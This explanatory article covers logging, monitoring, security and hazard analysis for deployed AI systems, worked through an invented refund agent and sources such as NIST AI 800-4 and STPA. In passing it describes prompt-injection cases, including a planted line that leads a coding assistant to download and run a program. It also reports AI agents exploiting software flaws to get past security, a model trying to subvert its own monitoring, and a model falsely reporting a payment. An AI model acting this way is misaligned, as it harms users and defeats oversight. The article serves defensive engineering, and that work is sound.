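# Logging, monitoring and security of deployed AI systems as part of their safety

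## What logging, monitoring and security cover in a deployed AI system

Logging, monitoring, security and incident response are meant to keep an AI system under control once it is in use. Its operators record what it does, watch for signs of trouble, keep intruders out of the system and the computers it runs on, and stop or repair it when something goes wrong. These measures are the system's operational controls. Most of them are older than modern AI, and engineers carried them over from ordinary software and computer security. Safety engineers count them as part of an AI system's safety because tests before release cannot reproduce everything that happens in use.

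Three kinds of organisation usually share the work. The developer builds the model, the deployer uses it in a product or process, and the cloud provider runs the computers the model runs on. One company can hold several of these roles. As Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, OpenAI develops and hosts the model behind ChatGPT and also provides the application, though it may rent servers from another company.

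### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose a large online retailer uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. An agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools as well as answering in text. This one can read a customer's order records and issue refunds. An outside developer trained the model and runs it as a service, and the retailer's software exchanges text with it over the network. Both companies rent their machines from the same cloud provider. The agent handles one million sessions a day, each a complete conversation with one customer. The example and its figures are invented.

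If a system handles a million sessions a day and an employee needs one minute to read each, reading a day's sessions would take about 16,700 hours, or more than 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Programs therefore have to do most of the monitoring, and people will see only the few sessions that a program flags.

### One request, layer by layer

A customer tells a retailer's AI agent that her blender arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. She sees her own messages and the agent's replies, but nothing in between. She does know whether the blender really was cracked and whether the agent's answer made sense to her. The retailer's computers hold neither fact, so reports from customers are useful. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), an industry coalition's scheme for deciding who is responsible for which part of an AI system, makes reporting anomalies one of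 the user's duties.

Her message goes first to the application, which the retailer operates. The application checks who she is, adds the retailer's standing instructions and a list of the tools the agent may use, and sends all of this to the model. The retailer is in the best position to see what the agent did because every message and action passes through its software, but it can review those events later only if it recorded them.

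At the model layer, the developer's service receives the text and produces more text, in this case a request to look up the order. The developer can in principle read all of it, including any reasoning the model writes out before it answers. The retailer may not get that reasoning, which CoSAI lists among the records to collect from agents "if available". The developer also serves many other companies, so it could notice the same trick phrase at fifty of them, which no single retailer could. But it may not look closely. Stein and colleagues observe that users and application developers often expect privacy from a model's host, although hosts may still process usage data anonymously for safety monitoring.

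The model's output is only text, and no money moves until the retailer's software acts on it. The software queries the order database, sends the result back to the model, receives a request to refund the blender, and calls the payment service. The staff who run that service can see the amount, the order number and the credential that authorised the call, but not the conversation, so they cannot tell a refund obtained with a false story from an honest one.

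The software runs on a cloud platform. The retailer's engineers create and change their machines, networks and permissions through a set of interfaces called the control plane, and the cloud provider can see that activity and how hard the machines are working. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud companies could help regulate AI, explains that these companies have to keep records because they need technical data for billing, managing resources and tracking service agreements. It estimates that they could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one at scale. That estimate covers only the type and size of the biggest AI workloads. A cloud provider could notice that one of the retailer's machines had begun sending out ten times its usual traffic, but it would not know whether the blender refund was right.

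The chips are at the bottom, and the cloud provider controls these too. It can measure their load and faults, but fraudulent and honest refunds put the same load on a chip. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes hardware mechanisms that verify whether only authorised processes are running. It adds that these mechanisms cannot catch every kind of threat and that some need specialised hardware.

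The customer's one request has by now left records in at least four places, controlled by several organisations. An engineer who wants to know why the agent paid has to link these records. The linked records of every step taken to handle one request or task are called a trace, and much of the practical difficulty in this field arises because no single party holds a complete trace by default. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, described the same problem for developers, who would need to monitor infrastructure that extends into partner companies, cloud providers and possibly the applications built on top. It recommended keeping a register of who has access to the model, how they access it, and where it runs.

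What each party can see also depends on how the deployer buys its AI. If the retailer had downloaded a model whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it on rented machines, the retailer would be the host and the developer would see nothing. If it had bought a finished chat product, the retailer itself might see very little. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), which looked for usage records for carbon accounting, found that companies calling a model directly or through a cloud provider could usually work from existing logs, though cloud customers' logs are kept in the provider's monitoring tools. Companies that relied on hosted chat or developer tools often had limited visibility or none. The records they lacked are largely the same ones needed to deal with fraud, and a deployer would do well to ask about them before it signs the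 contract.

The party that sees a problem may not be the one that has to fix it, and contracts often leave the responsibility for fixing it vague. Microsoft's AI guidance for cloud customers generally assigns security duties to whoever performs the task. CoSAI goes further and wants exactly one accountable party for each component. In one of its examples, which resembles the refund agent, an attacker uses a prompt injection (text written to override a model's instructions) to get personal data out of a customer chatbot. The model's developer is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the cloud provider for keeping its customers isolated from one another. The application's builder is responsible for checking inputs and limiting which data the chatbot can reach, and the organisation that deployed it for classifying the data and having a response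 procedure. The retailer is both builder and deployer of the refund agent.

Without such an assignment, CoSAI expects the model's developer to blame the configuration, the cloud provider to blame its customer, and the application team to blame the model's limits. It doesn't say how often this happens or give evidence that its scheme shortens the argument. The prediction is plausible, though, because each of the three would be looking at different records.

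### How the four kinds of work depend on one another

Logging means making and keeping records of what a system does. It uses telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself: logs, traces, and measurements such as response times. Monitoring means measuring the running system and comparing the result with what should be happening. Some monitoring analyses logs minutes or weeks later, and some checks requests as the system handles them. A runtime monitor is a mechanism that checks behaviour during operation and can raise an alert or block an action.

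Security protects the system, its data and its infrastructure from people who want to misuse, steal or break them. Incident response begins when the operators recognise that something has gone wrong. They stop the harm, restore the service and find out what caused the problem. An incident is an event that caused harm or a breach, and a near miss is one that could have done so but did not.

Suppose a fraudster discovers a sentence that gets the refund agent to pay out on goods that arrived in perfect condition, and posts it online. If the retailer keeps no record of the agent's payments and the conversations behind them, it may learn of the problem from its accountants at the end of the month. If it keeps the records but nobody monitors them, the losses continue even though the evidence is in storage. A monitor on the refund rate might alert an engineer within the hour, but she can act on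 the alert only if she has the access needed to switch off the refund tool and a procedure that authorizes her to do so. She then needs the logs to find which of the day's million sessions used the sentence.

If the fraudster has also stolen a password to the retailer's cloud account, he can delete the logs, leaving the monitor and the engineer without the records they need. Logging and security therefore depend on each other, because the logs also record logins, and a login at a strange hour or from a strange place is often the first sign of a stolen password. Logging also adds a security risk, since logs full of customers' names, addresses and complaints are themselves worth stealing. When the engineer writes up the incident, she will probably find that she needed some detail nobody had thought to record, which changes what the system logs from then on.

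### NIST's map of the field

The fullest recent attempt to set out what monitoring covers is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

The centre began with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories from them, partly by comparing its reviewers' own attempt with groupings that three language models produced. It then held three workshops in April and May 2025. One brought together 33 specialists from federal agencies, another 26 outside experts, and the third 157 attendees from NIST's AI Consortium, who criticised the draft categories. The literature review meanwhile grew to 87 papers, none released after June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into the revised categories,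 and reviewers tagged excerpts from the papers in the same way. The document puts the number of outside experts at about 200. (An appendix gives total attendance as over 250, though the three workshops add up to 216.)

Its definitions are broad. Post-deployment begins as soon as a system is in at least partial working operation, so a trial of the refund agent on one per cent of customers would count. Monitoring is "any type of measurement, potentially 'continuous'", which includes both a yearly field study and an alarm that fires in milliseconds. The document covers only the system and whatever interacts with it directly, and leaves out measurements of the wider world, such as how fast businesses adopt AI. It distinguishes six categories, and the examples in the right-hand column apply them to the refund agent.

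| Category | What operators want to know | Example at the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of refund decisions that match the returns policy, week by week |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times, and failed calls to the payment service |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | How often customers ask for a human after reading the agent's explanation |
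| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Messages that try to talk the agent into refunding a stranger's order |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant laws, standards and rules? | Whether the retailer deletes stored conversations when its retention policy requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether wrongful refusals fall more heavily on customers writing in a second language |

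The categories overlap, as the document acknowledges. The fraudster's sentence, for example, is a security matter, but it would first show up as fewer correct decisions. Security here also covers more than a network engineer might expect, including the possibility that the model itself is the adversary. One of the sample security questions is whether a model is trying to subvert its own monitoring.

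Operational monitoring and compliance each drew a smaller share of the material than most other categories, in both the workshops and the papers. This doesn't mean they matter less. Of the 157 people at the largest workshop, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and only about 24 said they worked for compute providers or model hosts (they could choose more than one role), so few ran infrastructure for a living. Ordinary software practice may also have already settled many of the operational questions, though not all of them. Rao and colleagues report that the main operational barrier is fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure, as in the blender refund example, with its four sets of records.

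The document describes best practices, validated methods and common terminology across the field as "nascent". One attendee complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and others asked who should do the monitoring or who may act on what it finds. Some of these complaints were to be expected, because the organisers asked attendees to name gaps and barriers, and the document collects opinions without testing any monitoring method. But the published papers contain the same complaints about missing standards and metrics. The unsettled terminology is an immediate problem for anyone judging a deployment, because a supplier who promises "continuous monitoring" may mean a runtime monitor on every refund or a dashboard that someone opens once a week, and no settled standard yet requires the supplier to say which.

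## Why safety engineers treat these controls as part of the system's safety

Safety engineers generally treat monitoring as part of a system's safety rather than an optional precaution after testing, for reasons they worked out on aircraft and chemical plants long before language models existed. Tests before release cannot rule out rare failures. Whoever controls a system needs accurate feedback from it. A simple fallback can limit the damage from a component that nobody can verify, but only if a monitor triggers the switch in time. An intruder can also alter a system after its safety assessment.

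### Clean tests and rare failures

Suppose the retailer puts its refund agent through 10,000 test sessions and finds no wrongful refund. Let p be the probability that a session goes wrong, and assume that the sessions are independent and resemble real traffic. The probability that n sessions in a row all go well is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

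(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations, and said it was valid for n above 30.

After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 300 wrongful refunds a day at a million sessions a day. The true number may be zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to show that. The retailer would need three million clean sessions, or three days' traffic, to lower the bound to one wrongful refund a day. It would need more than a billion, or three years' traffic, to lower it to one a year.

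The bound is easy to misuse. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that 95% bounds chosen out of caution can cause problems in later calculations. Suppose the retailer checked its 10,000 sessions for ten kinds of failure and found none. Adding the ten separate bounds gives 3,000 failures a day, but the same sessions give a bound of 300 for all ten kinds combined.

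Testing would take far longer for software where one failure can kill. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated the testing time for aircraft software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years on average to see a single failure.

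No retailer needs that level of reliability, and a company with a large computing budget could simulate three million customers. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that when faster computers make very long tests feasible, the doubt is then about the test equipment and whatever judges the results. Three million sessions are too many for people to read, so a program would have to judge them. If that program misses the same frauds as the agent, three million clean results are little evidence that the agent is reliable.

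Testers can also get more out of each test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a language model's answers to the same message vary. A message that the model refuses ten times may succeed on the thousandth attempt. They call the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour the message's elicitation probability. If n messages have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

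1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The few most dangerous messages often account for much of this risk. The researchers therefore took the ten highest values in a small test set and put them on a doubly logarithmic scale. They fitted a straight line to these values against the logarithm of the number of messages, then extended the line to larger numbers. In one experiment, they used 100 to 1,000 messages asking for dangerous chemical or biological instructions to forecast the worst message among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which matters more because a low forecast makes a developer overconfident.

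This improves on counting failures because it can give warning before any failure has occurred, but it has limits for the refund agent. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts up to about a thousand times the size of the test set, so a forecast from 10,000 test sessions would cover about ten days of traffic. They also assumed that test messages and real messages come from the same distribution. That assumption won't hold for the refund agent because fraudsters share what works, so this month's messages will not be a fair sample of next month's.

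### Counting repair as part of safety

If tests miss some failures, safety also depends on what happens after the first one. *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) includes this in the safety calculation. Suppose the software contains N dangerous faults, and engineers have a probability p_fix of correctly diagnosing and repairing the fault behind each failure. Each fault then causes an average of 1/p_fix failures before it is fixed, so all N cause at most N/p_fix failures on average, however long the system runs.

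His aircraft example assumes one fault and a p_fix of 0.1, which gives ten expected failures over the life of the whole fleet. He sets p_fix that low because investigators have to reconstruct a failure from in-flight recordings. In this model, the quality of those recordings directly affects safety. If better recordings raised p_fix to 0.5, the expected number of failures would fall from ten to two.

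The simple bound assumes that no more failures happen during a repair, which is true when an airline grounds its fleet. Suppose a fault in the refund agent affects one session in 10,000, or 100 a day, and p_fix is again 0.1. Engineers need ten failures on average to find the cause, and those happen in under three hours. If the fix takes three days and the agent keeps running, there will be about 300 more failures. In this case, being able to suspend the refund tool prevents far more harm than better logs would.

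Bishop acknowledged that regulators did not accept this kind of argument, partly because the first users could face a higher risk than later ones. The argument also fits language models less well than aircraft software. Bishop assumes that repairs add no new faults and that engineers nearly always repair a diagnosed fault in critical software correctly, but retraining a model or rewording its instructions can change its behaviour in unintended ways. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying which controls matter than for predicting the refund agent's losses.

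### Safety as a control problem

Some accidents happen even though every part works as its designers intended, so counting failures misses them. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that safety engineers should treat safety as a control problem, and component failure as only one way control can break down. Her model of how accidents happen is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes).

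In STAMP, a controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, which represents the state of that process. If the feedback is wrong, missing or late, the model can become inaccurate, and a decision that is reasonable given the model can then be dangerous.

Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. It did react, gas formed, and the pressure rose. An automatic protection system closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out, but this also trapped the gas. The reactor exploded even though every protection device had worked as designed up to that point.

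The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots, and the operators had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising. They expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart. They thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, so they added heat.

The refund agent has at least two such control loops. The agent controls refunds, and its information about an order comes from text sent by the retailer's software and the customer. An engineer controls the agent, and her information comes from dashboards and alerts. If the payment service confirms a refund late, the agent may treat the payment as failed and pay again. If the dashboard counts only software errors, the system will look healthy to the engineer while a fraudster collects repeated refunds. Both problems can occur without any component failing. On this view, collecting less telemetry to save money changes the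 safety design and deserves the same review as a change to the agent's permissions.

Leveson developed STAMP, and she analyzed Moerdijk after the event, when it was easy to see which readings would have helped. She concedes that few scientific studies compare the hazard-analysis method built on STAMP with its main rival in the process industry, and that the published ones have weaknesses. The more modest claim that people and programs make bad decisions when they have bad information doesn't depend on those studies.

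### A small hazard analysis of the refund agent

The method built on STAMP is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, draw the control loops, identify which control actions would be unsafe, and work out how each could come about.

For the refund agent, take three losses: the retailer loses money, an honest customer goes without money she is owed, and a stranger learns a customer's private details. The matching hazards are states of the whole system:

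- H1: the system pays refunds that the returns policy does not allow.
- H2: the system withholds refunds that the policy does allow.
- H3: the system discloses one customer's data to another person.

According to the handbook, analysts should keep causes out of this list of hazards. "The model hallucinates" would be a cause, and if analysts listed it as a hazard, they might overlook other causes of the same state, such as an out-of-date order database.

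An action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not take it when needed; takes it when it should not; takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or, if the action lasts for some time, stops it too soon or continues it too long. Each entry must also give the context, because an action such as issuing a refund is unsafe only in some circumstances. The analysts then ask what information the controller would need to avoid the mistake, and what feedback could supply it. In the handbook's aircraft example, a brake controller needs the wheel speeds to detect a skid and respond to it.

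| Unsafe action and its context | Feedback that would reveal it | Resulting log or monitor requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds an item that was not damaged (H1) | The warehouse's inspection of the returned item | Log the order number, amount and stated reason for every refund, and compare them with inspection results |
| The agent refunds or describes an order that belongs to somebody else (H1, H3) | The logged-in customer's identity and the order's owner, both taken from the retailer's own records | Compare the two before each lookup and payment, and block any mismatch |
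| The agent does not refund a customer whom the policy entitles to one (H2) | Complaints, and refusals that staff later reverse | Log refusals as fully as payments, and have staff review a random sample |
| The agent pays twice because confirmation of the first payment is late (H1) | The payment service's record of that request | Give every refund request a unique number, and alert on repeats |
| The agent reads out an address before the identity check has finished (H3) | The times of the check and of the disclosure | Record both in one trace, and block address lookups until the check succeeds |
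| The engineer does not suspend the refund tool while wrongful refunds continue (H1) | Refund totals compared with a normal day, updated every few minutes | Alert a named person, and log when she acts and when payments actually stop |
| The engineer ends the suspension before the fault is fixed, or leaves it in place afterwards (H1, H2) | Results from rerunning the failed cases, and the number of customers waiting | Record who restored the tool and on what evidence, and alert when the queue grows too long |

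The last two rows concern a person, so an analysis that covered only the model would have left them out. It would also have left out the requirement to confirm that payments stop when somebody presses the switch.

The fourth step is to ask why each unsafe action might happen. For the undamaged item, the agent believes the item is broken because the customer said so. That feedback comes from someone who stands to gain from the refund, and better reasoning by the agent would only partly solve that problem. The warehouse's inspection helps because the customer doesn't control it, but its result arrives days after the refund. The retailer has to decide whether to wait for it, and for which goods.

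The table is short and certainly incomplete. Leveson describes an experienced team that analysed a fertiliser plant using HAZOP, the process industry's usual method for identifying hazards. The team listed 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that contributed to a later hydrogen fire. Operators need some monitoring that does not depend on the analysts' list, such as random samples of ordinary sessions, to find hazards the analysts missed.

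### Switching to a simpler fallback

Three of the controls in the table help the retailer notice a wrongful refund only after the agent has paid it. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (Cruz, 2026), a short proposal for software that supervises agents as they work, points out that once an agent has reached a state from which it cannot recover, a log may explain the failure but will not undo it. Control engineers have a more developed answer, called runtime assurance, which uses checks during operation to keep a system within safe limits. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s.

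Simplex has three parts. A complex controller performs well, but nobody can verify it. A baseline controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A decision module monitors the system and chooses which controller runs it.

The switching rule uses a set S of states that the designers accept as safe, and a smaller set R of states from which the baseline controller can keep the system inside S. A car heading for a wall one metre away at 100 kilometres an hour is in S because it is still undamaged, but it is outside R because braking cannot prevent the crash. At each check, the decision module computes every state the system could reach before the baseline controller could take over at the next check. If all of those states lie in R, the complex controller stays in charge. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over immediately.

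The same reasoning applies to refunds that the agent pays before the goods have come back. Suppose the retailer will risk at most 50,000 dollars a day on them. The payment software limits these refunds to 1,000 dollars a minute, and the monitor's running total can be up to five minutes out of date. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback when its total reaches 45,000 dollars, because another 5,000 may already have gone out. The fallback is a fixed procedure that pays only after the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel.

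With these limits in place, early refunds cannot exceed 50,000 dollars a day, whatever the agent writes. Unlike the rule of three, this guarantee does not depend on an estimate of how often the agent goes wrong, and it holds on the first day. But the monitor must receive accurate totals, its margin must cover the longest delay, the agent must have no other way to pay, and engineers must have verified both the monitor and the fallback. Someone also has to set the conditions for returning control to the agent. Otherwise, the system may switch back and forth between the agent and the fallback, or stay in the fallback for weeks.

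The fallback also has to be safe when it takes over. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, notes that an immediate stop can be dangerous if a robot is balancing or carrying a load. Here the fallback limits wrongful payments but makes honest customers wait, so it reduces H1 and increases H2. The retailer may accept that delay when a customer is owed the price of a blender, but not when it is the price of a wheelchair.

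The approach works less well for disclosures of personal data. A running total of money is easy to check, but deciding whether a sentence reveals somebody's address can require judgement, and the retailer can't take the sentence back after the customer has read it. The retailer might use a second language model to check each reply, but that model would make its own errors and would be another component that nobody can verify.

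The retailer also cannot assume that the two models fail independently. If the agent and the checker each miss one attack in 100, both will miss the same attack only one time in 10,000, provided that attacks that fool the agent are no more likely than others to fool the checker. Butler and Finelli found no adequate justification for that assumption even for separately written versions of ordinary software. Bishop reads the empirical studies as showing that using separately written versions reduces failures by a factor of 100 at most. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, develop a way to reason about two different channels without evaluating the dependence between them. For the refund agent, the practical course is to use plain arithmetic and fixed permissions wherever they are enough, and the second model for the rest.

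### Intruders and the safety argument

All the arguments so far assume that the system in operation is the one the engineers assessed. An intruder with the right password could raise the 50,000-dollar limit, give the agent a second way to pay, or replace its standing instructions. The test results and the hazard analysis would then describe a system that no longer exists. Robin Bloomfield and colleagues at City, University of London, use the term security-informed safety for an approach that accounts for such tampering. In this approach, a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, has to cover deliberate attack, because a system that is not secure cannot be shown to be safe.

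An attacker also changes the probabilities. The rule of three assumes that failures occur at random. If one phrasing in ten million fools the refund agent, customers might use it by chance once in ten days, but a fraudster who finds it can use it a thousand times in an afternoon. Redundancy is less useful against an attacker for the same reason. A hardware fault is unlikely to disable the agent, the monitor and the fallback in the same minute, but someone who controls the retailer's cloud account can do so.

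Security controls therefore supply evidence for the safety case. Before relying on the spending limit, the retailer needs to know who can change it and needs an alert when anyone does. It also needs a way to confirm that the software and instructions now running are the versions it approved. If the developer hosts the model, the retailer cannot inspect the weights and has to depend on the developer for part of that assurance. The evidence can go out of date even if the system does not change, because a newly discovered flaw in a widely used program can give outsiders access that the safety case assumed they lacked.

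The STPA table can cover this without a separate method. The *STPA Handbook* has analysts ask whether an adversary could introduce each flaw in a controller's decision-making. In the row on the suspended refund tool, for example, an attacker could keep the engineer from acting by sending yesterday's normal totals to her dashboard.

A safety case for a capable AI agent cannot assume that only outsiders will try to get around the controls, because the agent itself may try. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security in pursuit of their goals.

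### Removing the hazard instead of watching it

In occupational safety, the hierarchy of controls ranks measures higher the less they depend on people doing the right thing. Eliminating the hazard ranks highest, followed by substituting something less dangerous, adding engineering barriers, setting rules and training workers, and providing protective equipment. An alert that a person has to read and act on belongs near the bottom, while an automatic block ranks higher, as an engineering barrier. A critic can fairly say that an operator who starts with monitoring should have tried to eliminate the hazard first.

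The criticism applies to the table above. The second row calls for a check that each order belongs to the customer asking about it. The retailer could instead build the lookup tool to retrieve only the logged-in customer's orders. The agent would then have no access to another customer's order, however persuasive the message. In the fourth row, the payment service could refuse a repeated request number, which is better than an alert after the customer has been paid twice. Leveson also wants engineers to design safety in from the start, and warns that late changes are costly and often introduce new problems.

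Elimination has limits, however. An agent that can pay refunds can pay wrongful ones, and the only way to remove that hazard is to take away its power to pay. Designers can also be mistaken about what they have eliminated. At Moerdijk, they believed a runaway reaction was impossible because scientists had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, but nobody repeated the test. The belief persisted despite similar incidents at other Shell plants. Leveson suggests that a simple check for changes in the catalyst could have given warning.

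The refund agent depends on similar assumptions: that the developer has not changed the model, that nobody has widened the lookup tool's permissions, and that the returns policy in the agent's instructions is current. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the general point that evidence for one configuration cannot be assumed valid after a material change. The first step is therefore to remove the hazards that can be removed, the second is to put automatic limits on the rest, and the third is to monitor both the limits and the assumptions behind the removals.

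### Complexity and false confidence

Every monitor is also another component that can go wrong. The protection system at Moerdijk kept liquid out of the flare, as intended, and in doing so helped cause the explosion. Hochstein expects something similar from AI agents that repair computer services without waiting for a person. He thinks they will handle many incidents well until they meet one they cannot solve and make it worse. Engineers will then have to understand both the original problem and what the agents have done to it. This is a forecast about agents with wide permissions, so it applies much less to a fixed spending limit. But it does give operators a reason to limit what an automatic response can do and to make sure a person can switch it off.

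False confidence is harder to prevent through design. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. An engineer who receives an alert for every large refund, but has 20 seconds to review each one and cannot see the conversation, is in that position. The retailer can truthfully tell an auditor that a person reviews large refunds, but this is almost no evidence that improper refunds are being stopped.

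If people trust a useful monitor too much, installing it can even increase losses. Suppose a retailer's AI agent issues 300 wrongful refunds a day, averaging 50 dollars each, for a daily loss of 15,000 dollars. The retailer installs a monitor that blocks 80% of them, which leaves 60 a day and cuts the loss to 3,000 dollars. Reassured, management raises the agent's refund limit, and the average wrongful refund grows to 500 dollars. The monitor still blocks 80% of wrongful refunds, but the 60 that get through now cost 30,000 dollars a day, twice the original loss.

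These problems are a reason to treat the monitor as a controller in the STPA analysis, with its own unsafe actions and missing feedback. They don't justify running the agent unmonitored, since the 300 wrongful refunds predate the monitor. Managers should also wait until tests have measured how much a monitor misses before relying on it to give an agent more power.

### Safety teams and security teams

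The last objection is a practical one, that safety engineers and security engineers trained separately and have conflicting habits. Safety engineers mostly study accidents and want stable systems, because each change can invalidate earlier evidence. Security engineers expect an opponent who adapts, and want to fix a flaw the day they learn of it. Safety engineers like to publish what went wrong so others can avoid it, while security engineers may need to keep the details secret until everyone has installed the fix. Putting both kinds of work under the heading of safety could lead each team to assume the other has dealt with a problem.

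For the refund agent, the conflict might arise when a login from an unfamiliar country suggests that somebody has stolen an engineer's password. The security team wants to shut down everything the account can reach, including the refund service. The customer team objects that thousands of people will go without their money because of a login that may be the engineer on holiday. A shared hazard analysis would at least list both losses together. Leveson notes that STPA can handle deliberate and accidental causes together, because it starts from the loss and works backwards.

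Before an alert arrives, managers have to decide how many honest customers the retailer should keep waiting to stop one thief, and name the person who may act on the alert. They can make that decision easier by building a switch that stops only the payments requested through the suspect account and leaves the rest of the service running.

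## Deciding what the log records

A switch that stops only the payments requested through one account is useful only if the retailer's records link each payment to an account. Software can log almost unlimited detail and still omit the one fact an engineer needs. Decisions about what to log should therefore start with the questions people will ask after an incident: what happened, in what order, on whose authority, with which version of the system, and with what effect.

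| Question | Fields that answer it |
|---|---|
| What happened? | The customer's messages, the documents the software retrieved, the model's output, and every tool call with its arguments and result |
| In what order? | Start and end times from synchronised clocks, and a link from each step to the step that caused it |
| On whose authority? | The session, the logged-in customer, the agent's identity, the credential it used, each permission decision with the rule behind it, and any approval or correction by a person |
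| With which version? | The model requested and the model that answered, the agent's software, its standing instructions, its tools, and the permission rules |
| With what effect? | The payment service's own confirmation, and later evidence such as warehouse inspections, complaints and reversals |

Operators can easily forget to log the documents a system retrieves. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes a coding assistant that a user asks to set up a popular software project. An attacker has added a line to the project's description telling any AI to download and run a program, and the assistant does so. If the log held only the user's request and the assistant's commands, an engineer would see a harmless request followed by an unexplained download.

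The log should record permission decisions that allow an action as well as those that refuse one. If the log shows that a rule allowed a payment, the engineer knows to examine that rule, whereas a missing record suggests that nothing checked the payment. When a person approves an action, the log should also include what they could see and how long they took.

The record of an action should come from the software that carried it out. A model can write that it has refunded a customer when no payment took place, so its account is evidence only of what it told the customer.

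### Traces and spans

A trace consists of spans, each of which records one step, such as a call to the model or a database query. A span has a name, a start and end time, its own identifier, the trace's identifier, and the identifier of its parent, the step that caused it. Other named fields, called attributes, hold details such as the model's version. Software can use the parent identifiers to arrange the spans as a tree, even if they arrive out of order from several machines.

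OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common telemetry formats, has a standard structure for an agent's tree of spans. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes a top span that covers the agent's whole task, with a span below it for each model call and each tool use.

### A disputed refund

The following trace is invented. A customer ordered a blender for 89 dollars and a kettle for 151 dollars, and told the refund agent on 3 November that the blender had arrived cracked. The agent refunded all 240 dollars. Three days later, the warehouse opened her parcel and found only the blender. The retailer asked for 151 dollars back, and she refused because the agent had told her she could keep the kettle.

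| Span | Parent | Start (UTC) | Step | Details recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 14:02:07.1 | Invoke refund agent | Session S-48213; customer C-9917; agent version 3.8; standing instructions version 52 |
| 2 | 1 | 14:02:07.3 | Call model | Model requested and dated version that answered; customer's message; output asks for an order lookup |
| 3 | 1 | 14:02:09.0 | Run tool: look up order | Order 5531; result lists blender, 89 dollars, and kettle, 151 dollars |
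| 4 | 3 | 14:02:09.1 | Check permission | Allowed: order belongs to logged-in customer; rules version 19 |
| 5 | 1 | 14:02:09.9 | Retrieve returns policy | Document RP-12, revision 7, with the text supplied to the model |
| 6 | 1 | 14:02:10.4 | Call model | Same model version; output asks to refund 240 dollars, reason "damaged item" |
| 7 | 1 | 14:02:12.2 | Run tool: issue refund | Order 5531; 240 dollars; request R-70418; result "success" |
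| 8 | 7 | 14:02:12.2 | Check permission | Held: refunds above 200 dollars need staff approval; rules version 19 |
| 9 | 7 | 14:02:12.3 | Human approval | Employee E-2207 approved at 14:02:26.1; screen displayed amount and reason, but not the items |
| 10 | 7 | 14:02:26.5 | Pay (payment service's record) | Credential of refund agent; request R-70418; 240 dollars; status "success" |
| 11 | 1 | 14:02:27.9 | Call model | Output tells customer the whole order is refunded and she need return only the blender |
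| Added 6 November | linked by R-70418 | 09:15:00.0 | Warehouse inspection | Blender returned, cracked; kettle not returned; refund due 89 dollars |

Span 5 suggests that the error came from an outdated policy rather than from the model confusing the two items. Revision 7 of the policy entitled a customer to a refund of the whole order if one item was damaged. Revision 8, which took effect on 2 November, limited the refund to the damaged item, but the search index still held the old text a day later. The agent applied the policy it received, so a better model would probably have refunded the same amount.

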